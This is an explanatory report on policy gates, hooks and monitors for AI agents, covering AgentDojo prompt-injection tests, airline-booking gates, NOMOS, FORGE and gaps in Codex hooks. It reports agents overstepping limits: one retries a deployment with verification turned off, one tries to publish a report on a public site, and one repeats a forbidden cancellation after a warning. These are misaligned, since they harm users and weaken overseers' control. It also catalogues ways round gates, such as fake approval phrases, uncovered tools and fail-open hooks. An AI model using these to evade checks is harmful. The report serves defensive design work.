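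These judges saw only the text of an instruction, with no conversation or tool call. In a second test, Ray measured the value of context with 123 pairs of cases. The action was identical within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

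A third test added a short phrase to the text the judges read, claiming an administrator's approval. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges, and Gemma's went from 23% to 80%. It fell for two Claude models from 2025, though this could be chance. The phrase would not affect hooks for the cap and revocation rules, because they never read such text.

Finally, Ray placed two of the judges in front of a working agent and ran 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions under each condition.

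| Judge | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. It also reduced the share of office tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack on those tasks succeeded without a gate. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. The agent and both judges were small models, so the rates are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

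Ray then repeated the 389 tasks on which attacks had sometimes worked. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. Some of those five may be due to chance, because results also varied between repeats. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these tasks the first time and 38 the second. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking can send an agent into a different attack, but they are weaker evidence than that.

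### Writing the rules in AgentSpec and FORGE

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. One example concerns transfers to people outside the user's family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the assistant asks the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a set action, or have the model reconsider.

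Someone has to write the condition as a function, usually in Python. For the daily cap, the function would look up the stored total. For the personal-data rule, AgentSpec suggests a condition called `contains_sensitive_info`. Its function still has to make the same uncertain judgement as before, even though the condition looks as exact in the rule as `is_to_family_member`. Ray classes AgentSpec as an exact gate only on the assumption that its conditions give correct answers.

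Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 25 kinds of risky code. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and most of the others did not contain the expected flaw. The researchers then examined the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules for the same risks they tested, so the result shows that the language can express rules for known risks, but not that those rules would catch unforeseen ones.

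FORGE, a system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, adds a record of where data came from. Its rules use Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. This rule blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted material influenced it and it may carry secrets:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links showing which events could have influenced which. If the agent reads a secret file, FORGE marks the result and everything that depends on it as secret. When the agent later proposes an email, a hook can apply the rule by following these links backwards to check whether secret data could have influenced the email, without interpreting the text.

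A developer could treat the personal-data rule in the same way, by marking customer records as personal and blocking any email that depends on them unless the recipient is approved. The hook could enforce this new rule exactly, but it would differ from the original. FORGE treats each reply from the model as depending on every message the model was given, so once the agent has read a customer record, even an email about lunch would count as carrying personal data. Schneider observed that monitors meant to stop information leaks enforce a stricter rule than the one intended. The new rule would also miss personal data from unmarked sources.

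In one test by Palumbo and colleagues, a document contained planted instructions to email top-secret files to an outsider. An agent with only a warning in its prompt leaked the files in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent never leaked them and still sent the harmless email in every trial.

In a larger test on AgentDojo, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks when more attacks were blocked. With a standard defence that repeats the user's request, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding a strict FORGE policy, which blocked important actions whenever the conversation contained untrusted material, cut successful attacks to 0.6% but also cut completed tasks to 33.2%. A finer policy checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from. With it, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

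FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and the facts it uses are correct. It also has no built-in support for time, so anyone writing a daily cap would have to manage the dates by hand.

### Four types of rule

| Type of rule | Example | What the hook needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidable from one call | Email only approved addresses | The call and a correct list | Every way of sending must reach the hook |
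| Decidable with memory | Daily cap; nothing sent after revocation | Records that the agent can't change, and a trusted clock for the cap | Wrong records lead to wrong decisions |
| Dependent on judgement | No personal data to unapproved recipients | A judge and a threshold | Fewer misses mean more false blocks |
| Not enforceable before the act | A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No hook is enough; a monitor must hold payments back, or the rule must change | The hook can't know what the agent will do later |

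## What fixed checks changed for an airline booking agent

An airline's rules on cancelling and changing bookings mostly depend on facts in its database, such as the fare class and the time of booking, so fixed code can check them exactly. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four such checks on an agent that serves airline customers. With the checks, the agent completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%. One check accounted for most of the gain, while another was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals.

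### Violations that raise no error

The test used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings. The agent's instructions include the airline's written policy, which first appeared in the benchmark's earlier version, *τ-bench* (2024). Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers can cancel, but others need travel insurance that covers their reason. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must not cancel it.

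The booking tools enforce none of these rules. According to the policy, the API through which the agent changes bookings "does not check these for the agent". If the agent asks to cancel a booking that exists, the tool cancels it, even if the policy forbids it. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation. The database is wrong, but no error appears, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well. An operator can't simply retry the failed conversations, because nothing marks them as failed.

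With OpenAI's budget model gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database in the wrong state without causing a tool error. These may not all be policy violations, since booking the wrong flight would have the same result.

### The four gates

Each gate is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and either allows or refuses the call. It changes nothing and doesn't use a language model.

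| Gate | Calls it checks | What it reads | When it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking | Fare class, booking time, insurance, flights already flown | The policy gives no ground for cancelling |
| Baggage | Changing the number of bags | Cabin, membership level, current bags | The call removes bags or charges wrongly for free ones |
| Passenger count | Changing passenger details | Number of passengers in the booking and in the call | The number would change |
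| Read before write | Any change to a record | Which records the agent has read in this session | The agent has not read the record |

The gates run in order until one blocks the call. The agent then receives the reason instead of the tool's usual result. Reddy and colleagues made each gate let the call through if the gate itself hits an error, so that a bug in one wouldn't block permitted changes.

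Gates like these can't verify every condition in the policy. For example, the database can show that a customer bought insurance, but not that the customer is really ill.

### Results with two models

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, and another model played the customer. The benchmark's own software checked whether each run had succeeded. Because the results of five runs per task could be due to luck, they repeated the test with 15 new random seeds. They also tested a stronger agent, gpt-5.2, but did not replicate that test.

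| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

Given the replication, lucky runs probably don't explain the gain with gpt-4o-mini. However, the replication used the same 50 tasks, so it provides little evidence of how the gates would do on others. Tripling the number of runs hardly narrowed the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks.

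The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. The share of tasks that it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked an action. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The gates blocked a call in 43 of gpt-5.2's 250 runs, so the stronger model also attempted forbidden changes. Newer models have since outperformed both. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely complete more than 80% of its airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try.

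A gate helps more when the agent more often attempts something the gate can catch. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this on the airline tasks with 16 rules that a language model wrote from the policy. The gate raised the success rate from 39% to 54% for Qwen3-235B, a large open model. For the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B, the rate went from 73% to 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

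Without the gate, the larger model made a forbidden change in 24% of its runs, and the smaller model did so in 3.5%. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed, and the gate could not detect those.

### Auditing the gates one by one

Overall results can improve even when one gate blocks correct changes, so Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution, which lists the changes a correct agent would make. They counted a refusal as right if the reference solution did not include the blocked change, and wrong if it did. They also audited a fifth gate, for basic economy bookings, which they left out of the final set.

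| Gate | Right refusals | Share right | Change in success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 of 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 70 of 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 2 of 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 15 of 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 of 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but most of its refusals are wrong. Running it again can't reveal these errors, so someone has to compare its refusals with what the policy permits.

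The audit counts false blocks but not misses, so even the cancellation gate's perfect score doesn't show that it caught every forbidden cancellation. The audit may also overcount false blocks by the read-before-write gate. If the agent tries to make a correct change without first reading the record, the gate's rule requires a refusal, but the audit counts that refusal as a false block because the reference solution makes the same change.

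The last column shows how success changed when the researchers removed one gate from the set of five. Success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. Removing the passenger-count gate raised it by 4 points, even though all nine of that gate's refusals were right. A correct refusal can still leave the agent stuck, although differences this small may also be chance.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The gate correctly refused 161 calls, which supports their conclusion. The removal test alone does not support it, because removing the gate lost only 2 points, far less than the overall gain of 12. Other gates may have refused some of the same calls, which could explain the small loss.

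### A false claim and a repeated request

In task 48, a customer asks to cancel a booking and claims to have made it that morning, which would be within the 24-hour limit. The record shows that the booking is 13 days old, according to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a page from a project that builds policy checks for agents. The cancellation gate uses the record rather than the customer's claim. The models gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, both from OpenAI, handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

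In SASY's test, Claude Opus 4.5 handled this task correctly in all five runs with only the policy in its prompt. Reddy and colleagues argue that better instructions could not solve this case, because the model already knows the rule and is misled about the facts. That goes too far, because an agent can look up the booking date for itself.

A gate can refuse a forbidden change without getting the agent to find a permitted solution. On task 39, gpt-4o-mini kept making requests that the gate refused, and it failed all five runs. The gates also worsened gpt-5.2's results on three tasks where they had refused calls.

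### Where the gates added little

Reddy and colleagues ran two more tests where they expected little benefit. In the retail part of τ²-bench, many of the tools enforce the shop's rules themselves. For instance, an agent that tries to cancel a shipped order gets an error, and nothing changes. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers also found a bug that made a gate refuse corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

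The other test used BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call functions. The gate never blocked a call in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Bad calls in BFCL usually return an error, so the gate had few silent violations to prevent.

A company that controls its own tools may therefore do better to put the rules inside them. A gate is more useful when the tool belongs to someone else or is hard to change.

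The gates raised success by 12.4 points on the full set of airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they often led to violations. A demonstration on hand-picked tasks can therefore greatly overstate how much a gate would help in ordinary use.

### Does the block help, or the explanation?

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from giving the agent a reason for each refusal rather than from the block itself.

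In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of blocking an agent's call separately from the effect of explaining the block. Their gate checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They ran five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In another, it also received the rule the call had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

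| Condition | Task success | Blocked calls | Refused actions later completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | – | – |
| Refusal only | 68.9% | 983 | 34 of 620 |
| Refusal with rule and hint | 70.9% | 719 | 48 of 526 |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts and helped agents meet the missing requirement. Its 2-point effect on overall task success could be due to chance. Most refused actions never went through, but many of them should not have gone through anyway.

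Success did not rise above the level without a gate, although it did in the airline experiment. With bare refusals it fell by 3.8 points, more than chance would easily explain. The likely reason is that the gate had few failures to prevent but could still interrupt legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden changes in only 28 of the 1,390 runs without a gate, though they describe this as a minimum.

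Zhang and colleagues compared refusal with two weaker measures, using Qwen3-235B on the airline tasks. One showed the agent what the rules implied for the booking it was looking at. The other refused a forbidden change once, explained why, and let it through if the agent repeated the request.

| Measure | Task success | Forbidden changes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
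| Show what the rules imply | 52% | 4 |
| Warn once, then allow | 49% | 8 |
| Refuse | 54% | 0 |

The differences in success between the last three are small enough to be due to chance, so information may help the agent complete tasks about as much as a block does. But only the firm refusal stopped every forbidden change. In one run with warnings, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent repeated the forbidden request "as a goodwill gesture".

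Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a prompt that stressed the rules, or a step in which the model reviews its own work, would do as well as their gates. They also wrote the gates from the policy and evaluated them on the same set of tasks, so the gates may fit those tasks unusually well. Freezing the gates and then testing them on new tasks would be fairer.

The evidence of a benefit also comes from a single domain. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and tasks likely to lead agents to break those rules, but found none. The closest was an office benchmark called WorkBench, but agents rarely broke its rules. The researchers also say their method doesn't suit rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement.

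### NOMOS: turning a written policy into gates

Writing gates by hand takes time, and someone has to update them whenever the policy changes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that generates gates from a policy document. A language model helps to write the rules but plays no part in enforcing them. NOMOS works in four steps:

1. Parse. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
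2. Extract. A language model turns the clauses into candidate rules, and does so five times because its answers vary. It must choose from a fixed list of conditions that people have already programmed, such as "the cabin is basic economy".
3. Resolve. Code checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that cannot. It then keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
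4. Materialize. Code writes out the final rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The third step matters because a gate enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. One clause in the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. NOMOS exempted those two tools and kept the rest of the rule.

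These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's candidate rules and 13% of the retailer's. Removing duplicates and minority candidates left 10 airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate test with all the checks off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work.

### Which facts the gate accepts

While the agent works, the NOMOS gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the model's output. If planted text leads the agent to conclude that "the user has approved this transfer", the gate still has no record of an approval.

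A user's confirmation counts for only one attempted change. In one recorded case, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again without asking. The gate refused the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. This rule is stricter than the airline policy in FORGE, the system from the previous section. Palumbo and colleagues' policy accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and does not tie it to a particular booking.

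An attacker who can add an entry to an account's transaction history can get around a rule that allows payments to anyone in that history. Yu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

### Results and speed

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on the same airline domain and on 114 retail tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a gate always looks perfect when judged by the rules it enforces.

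| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The high violation rate without a gate depends partly on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues required a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the airline rate without a gate falls to 36.8%, and the gate's improvement in violation-free success for retail nearly disappears. The airline agent also made only 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it.

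The 8.4-point gain in airline task success and the small loss in retail could both be due to chance. The gain in consistency was clearer, with the share of airline tasks that succeed in all three attempts rising from 23% to 37%.

NOMOS took about three microseconds per decision. When the researchers used a language model to check each change instead, task success was similar, but the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 with NOMOS.

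The company behind NOMOS has not released the software, so outsiders can't regenerate its rules. They can inspect those rules and the hand-written ones used for scoring, because the company has published both.

### How errors carry over into the gate

A rule can work as designed and still misstate the policy. Yu and colleagues found several kinds of error:

- Too broad. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", NOMOS produced a rule against any change to the flights or cabin of such a booking. Another clause allows customers to upgrade their cabin. In recorded conversations, the researchers found four permitted upgrade requests that the rule would refuse. The hand-written scoring rules contained the same mistake, so the violation rates could not reveal it.
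- Missing. NOMOS produced no retail rules about where a refund may go or about exchanging an item for an identical one. These two gaps account for 21 of the 40 retail violations that remained.
- Reversed. A telecom policy says to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue.

The reversed rule passed all the checks in the third step because nothing was wrong with its structure. The researchers caught it by replaying the rules over conversations recorded without a gate. In conversations that had ended successfully, it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This kind of replay takes little effort and can find a rule that blocks ordinary work, but it is less useful for finding a missing rule, because a missing rule blocks nothing.

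Some errors come from the policy itself. Yu and colleagues had to write their own policies for tests on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Their first banking policy required the customer to confirm each action in a separate message. AgentDojo's simulated customers give only one instruction, so the gate blocked legitimate tasks until the researchers rewrote the policy.

A policy can also be too permissive. The travel policy banned sending passport and card details to addresses the user had not named. In one attack, planted instructions led the agent to email those details to an address the user had named for another purpose, and the gate allowed it.

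A rule that stops attacks can also block too much ordinary work to be useful. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS mostly allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. In many of those tasks, the agent has to act on something it finds while reading, such as an article a colleague has posted. In banking, where users more often name the payee or have paid them before, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

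## Why OpenAI's Codex hooks do not cover every route to an action

The airline agent could change a booking only through a few tools, so four short functions could check every change. A coding agent can usually change the same file in several ways, such as with an editing tool, a shell command or a tool on a connected server. OpenAI describes the pre-action hook in Codex, its coding agent, as a "guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool.

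### Which tools the hooks cover

OpenAI's documentation carried that wording on May 26, 2026, although by then the hooks covered more than they had at first. The earliest version ran hooks only for Bash, the shell tool. In April 2026, version 0.124.0 extended them to `apply_patch`, the tool Codex uses to edit files, and to tools that connect through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. According to *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (2026), users had requested hooks for file edits more than any other improvement.

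| Type of tool | Does the pre-action hook run? |
|---|---|
| Simple shell commands | Yes |
| Shell commands run through the newer `unified_exec` mechanism | Not always |
| File edits through `apply_patch` | Yes |
| Tools on connected MCP servers | Yes |
| Other local tools | By default since a code change of May 23, 2026, with two exceptions |
| Web search and other hosted tools | No |

The second row matters most for a hook that looks for dangerous commands. OpenAI says the hooks do not fully cover `unified_exec`, the mechanism that lets Codex exchange input and output with a command while it runs.

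abhinav-oai (2026), in *Default function tools into tool hooks*, explains the change of May 23. Until then, the code for each local tool had to connect itself to the hook system, and a developer who added a tool could easily forget this step. Now a local tool triggers hooks unless its developer opts out. Two tools that deal with code already running have opted out for now. OpenAI's documentation three days later still listed only shell commands, file edits and MCP tools, so a team that wants to rely on the wider coverage should test it on the version it has installed.

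Another Codex hook, PermissionRequest, can also refuse an action. It runs only when Codex is about to ask for approval, so it does not check actions that need none.

### A project that accepted the gap

An open-source project published under the name serpro69 ran into these limits when its developers moved their rules from Claude Code to Codex. One rule forbids the agent to read certain files, such as `.env` files, which often contain passwords and keys. The developers could attach hooks to Claude Code's reading tools as well as its shell, but Codex did not run hooks for `read_file` or `web_search`.

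The developers describe their two-layer response in *ADR 0005*, a short document explaining the technical decision. A hook on the shell tool blocks commands that would read a listed file or make certain web requests. For everything else, a hook at the start of the session adds the rules to the model's context and asks it to follow them. The developers say models usually comply with such instructions, but accept that a determined or prompt-injected model could ignore them.

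They said they accepted the gap because they expected OpenAI to close it, thought the instructions were good enough for their purposes, and did not want to delay support for Codex. They considered wrapping `read_file` in their own MCP tool, which would have refused to read the listed files, but decided that this would add too much complexity. The wrapper would have helped only if they could also take the original tool away from the agent.

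This is a reasonable choice for rules that mostly prevent careless reading, but a company whose `.env` files contain production passwords would do better to keep those files off the machine where the agent works.

On April 26, 2026, the developers noted that Codex hooks now covered file edits and MCP tools. They still had to write hook entries and scripts for those tools, and listed this as work to do. Wider coverage in a product does not protect a project until someone extends the project's hooks to match. OpenAI's change in May may also have extended coverage to file reads, if `read_file` counts as an ordinary local tool, but hooks still do not cover web search.

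### An edit that the hook missed

A hook can also miss a tool that the harness would have let it check. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes asking IBM's coding agent Bob Shell to change a small Java application without touching its configuration. Eisele wrote a hook that allowed edits only in two source directories and attached it to the tool `write_file`.

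The agent made the requested changes and the application's test passed. Eisele then looked at the tool calls and found that the hook had never run, because the agent had used another editing tool, `apply_diff`. Both edits were in permitted directories, so nothing went wrong, but the hook would not have stopped an edit in a forbidden directory.

Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools, and it then blocked an edit that the rule allowed. The script looked for the tool's arguments under a different name from the one Bob Shell used, and it blocked any call it could not read. The false block exposed this problem immediately, whereas the earlier miss had gone unnoticed because the test passed.

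A path can start with a permitted directory and still lead elsewhere through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another file. Eisele's script therefore works out where the path leads before deciding whether the file's location is permitted.

Eisele recommends testing three things: which tools the hook covers, what input it receives and what changes on disk. To test coverage, a team could ask the agent to make a harmless but forbidden edit with each editing tool. To test the input, the team could run the hook script on input saved from a real session. Comparing the files before and after a task is probably the most useful test, because it can reveal a forbidden edit whichever tool the agent used.

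In an earlier post, *IBM Bob Lifecycle Hooks for Agentic Development*, Eisele (2026) argues that the final decision should come from continuous integration, the automated checks that a shared server runs on proposed code changes. These checks can inspect a change regardless of how the agent made it, but they run too late to stop actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email.

### Five kinds of gap

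| Gap | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A tool without a hook | Web search in Codex | Turn the tool off, or restrict it in the harness's settings |
| The same effect through another tool | The edit that Eisele's hook missed | Cover every tool with that effect, and limit access to the file or service itself |
| An effect that the arguments don't show | A command that runs a script | Work out the effect before deciding, as the Tether system tries to do |
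| A check that fails open | A hook that crashes | Make it fail closed, and test it by breaking it on purpose |
| Settings the agent can edit | A hook stored in the project's folder | Use managed hooks in a place where the agent can't write |

OpenAI uses the first of these defences itself. *Running Codex safely* describes how the company restricts Codex for its own staff. One setting limits web search to pages from OpenAI's cache, so no hook has to inspect the searches.

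Limiting access to the resource is the broadest defence in the table. If the agent's account has no permission to change a file, the change fails whichever tool the agent tries. But permissions are coarse. They can block all changes to a customer database, but they can't easily allow only refunds below a certain amount.

Some of the ways Codex fails open mainly affect teams that copy hooks from Claude Code. A Claude Code hook can return "ask" to have a person decide. According to the May documentation, Codex did not support "ask" from a pre-action hook. It reported an error and continued with the call, so a rule that had required a person's approval no longer did. Codex also skipped hooks that use a language model to decide. A team moving to Codex should check every answer its hooks can give and use "deny" where it had relied on "ask".

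Since version 0.148.0, released on August 17, 2026, Codex has also been able to run hooks in the background while the agent keeps working. According to *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026), Codex ignores any decision that a background hook returns. This is fine for logging, but a security check that is moved to the background to save time can no longer block an action.

Codex asks the user to review each hook before it first runs, and stores a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the approved version. If the hook's definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews the new version. This prevents an unfamiliar hook from running unnoticed, but it also means that when a team updates a protective hook, each developer goes without its protection until they review it. Managed hooks avoid this delay because Codex trusts them automatically, and users can't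 disable them from the hook menu. However, the company has to install the scripts itself and keep them safe from changes.

### When an agent tries another way

How much a gap matters depends partly on what the agent does after a refusal or failure. Refusals are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included at least one denial by auto mode, the model-based check described later.

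Most agents that try another route are probably trying to finish the task. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where outsiders could have seen it. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next. Nothing suggests that a rule had blocked the upload, so Claude does not appear to have been evading one. A hook that checked only uploads to the internal drive would not have stopped the attempt to publish.

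In the deployment case mentioned earlier, the agent got past a safeguard by trying again with verification turned off after a preliminary check failed. Programmers sometimes do the same for good reasons, but the user had not authorised it, and the deployment could have affected systems that other people used. Anthropic observes that such overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

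An agent that is trying to defeat a rule is a different problem, because it has a reason to search for gaps and to make its actions look harmless. An attacker can use prompt injection to make a model behave this way even if the model has no such aim of its own.

Covering the obvious alternative routes and explaining the rule may be enough protection when an agent is only trying to finish its task. An agent that is trying to defeat the rule may find any remaining gap, so the developer needs limits that work without the agent's cooperation, such as a sandbox or an account with few permissions.

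### Getting the agent to accept a refusal

When Anthropic's auto mode refuses an action, the refusal tells the agent to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer approach, but not to work around the block. The author of a hook can include a similar instruction in the reason that the model receives. The reason should state the whole rule, such as "Do not change the configuration by any method; ask the user." A narrower message, such as "This tool cannot edit the configuration," can encourage the agent to try another tool.

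Some evidence suggests that explaining refusals helps. In the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, agents received fewer refusals when each refusal included the rule and a hint. However, the experiment measured repeated attempts at refused actions and did not check whether agents found a way around the gate. An agent under an attacker's control may also ignore the explanation, because it is only text.

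Anthropic therefore limits refusals. After the check refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on auto mode and asks the user to approve actions. In an unattended run, Claude Code ends the process instead. The limit works whatever the agent's motive, but it counts only the attempts that the check catches, so an agent that finds a gap on its second try never reaches it.

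A developer could build a similar limit into a hook by storing a count of refusals. As documented in May, a Codex pre-action hook could keep refusing calls but could not stop the agent altogether.

Companies can also try to train models to accept refusals. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on September 14, 2026, is a draft set of rules for how Microsoft's own models should behave (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It was asking for feedback and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

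If training works, such a rule could help in situations that no developer foresaw, including the failed upload. It could also make mistaken blocks more disruptive. Anthropic wants the agent to continue after a refusal, so that a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. An agent that gives up whenever a check blocks it would fail the whole task, even if a permitted method existed. The result depends largely on whether the model can tell a permitted alternative from a way around the rule. A code of conduct cannot guarantee that it will, so it does not replace a gate.

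### Deny lists and allow lists

A deny list blocks only the actions on it, so a harmful action left off the list will run. An allow list permits only the actions on it, so an omission blocks a harmless action instead.

Deny lists are easy to introduce because ordinary work continues as before, but someone has to think of every dangerous action in advance. Anthropic faced this problem when it designed auto mode. Many users had written permission rules that allowed any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python. Those rules would have let dangerous commands skip the model-based check, so auto mode sets aside the ones Anthropic knows to be too broad. The company concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

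An allow list handles unforeseen actions better, since it refuses them by default. But a coding agent uses so many different commands that people tire of adding them one at a time, and the broader rules they write instead can leave the list protecting very little. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, which allow nearly as much because a program can do almost anything.

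A strict list can also block ordinary work. In the Slack test by Yu and colleagues, the strict rules stopped every attack but also most of the legitimate tasks.

One hook can combine both kinds of list without its author noticing. Eisele's script used an allow list to refuse edits outside certain directories, but the hook ran only for the tools named in its matcher, so any other tool could edit files unchecked. A developer can close that gap by making the hook run for every tool and refuse those it doesn't recognise. In Codex, however, some tools never trigger a hook, so they would still go unchecked.

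When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A destination left off both lists therefore prompts a request for approval instead of being wrongly allowed or blocked. This works well when new destinations are rare and someone is available to judge them. If the agent meets dozens a day, people may start approving them without looking, and if it meets one overnight, the task has to wait until morning.

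## How Tether judges a command by its effects

Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, runs a shell command on a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the result only if the policy allows what the command did. With a hook that only reads the command, its effects have to be predicted from the text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on recorded runs of coding agents, in which the system blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs.

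### What the text of a command leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` tool follows instructions in a separate file, the Makefile. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe two projects where the agent proposes this command. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. A check that examines only the command must give the same result in both projects.

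The shell can also fill in part of a command just before running it. In 2015, the updater for the games platform Steam looked up the location of Steam's folder, put it in a variable and deleted everything at that location. If the lookup failed, the variable was empty, and the command deleted every file that the user had permission to change.

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) uses this bug to introduce SaSh, a program that simulates a script's possible behaviour without running it. SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. The standard checking tool, which looks for suspicious patterns, found 42. Analysing a script's text can therefore catch far more than searching it for `rm -rf`. But SaSh needs a description of what each outside program does, and a script the agent has just created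 won't have one. SaSh also looks for accidents under ordinary conditions and does not consider malicious inputs.

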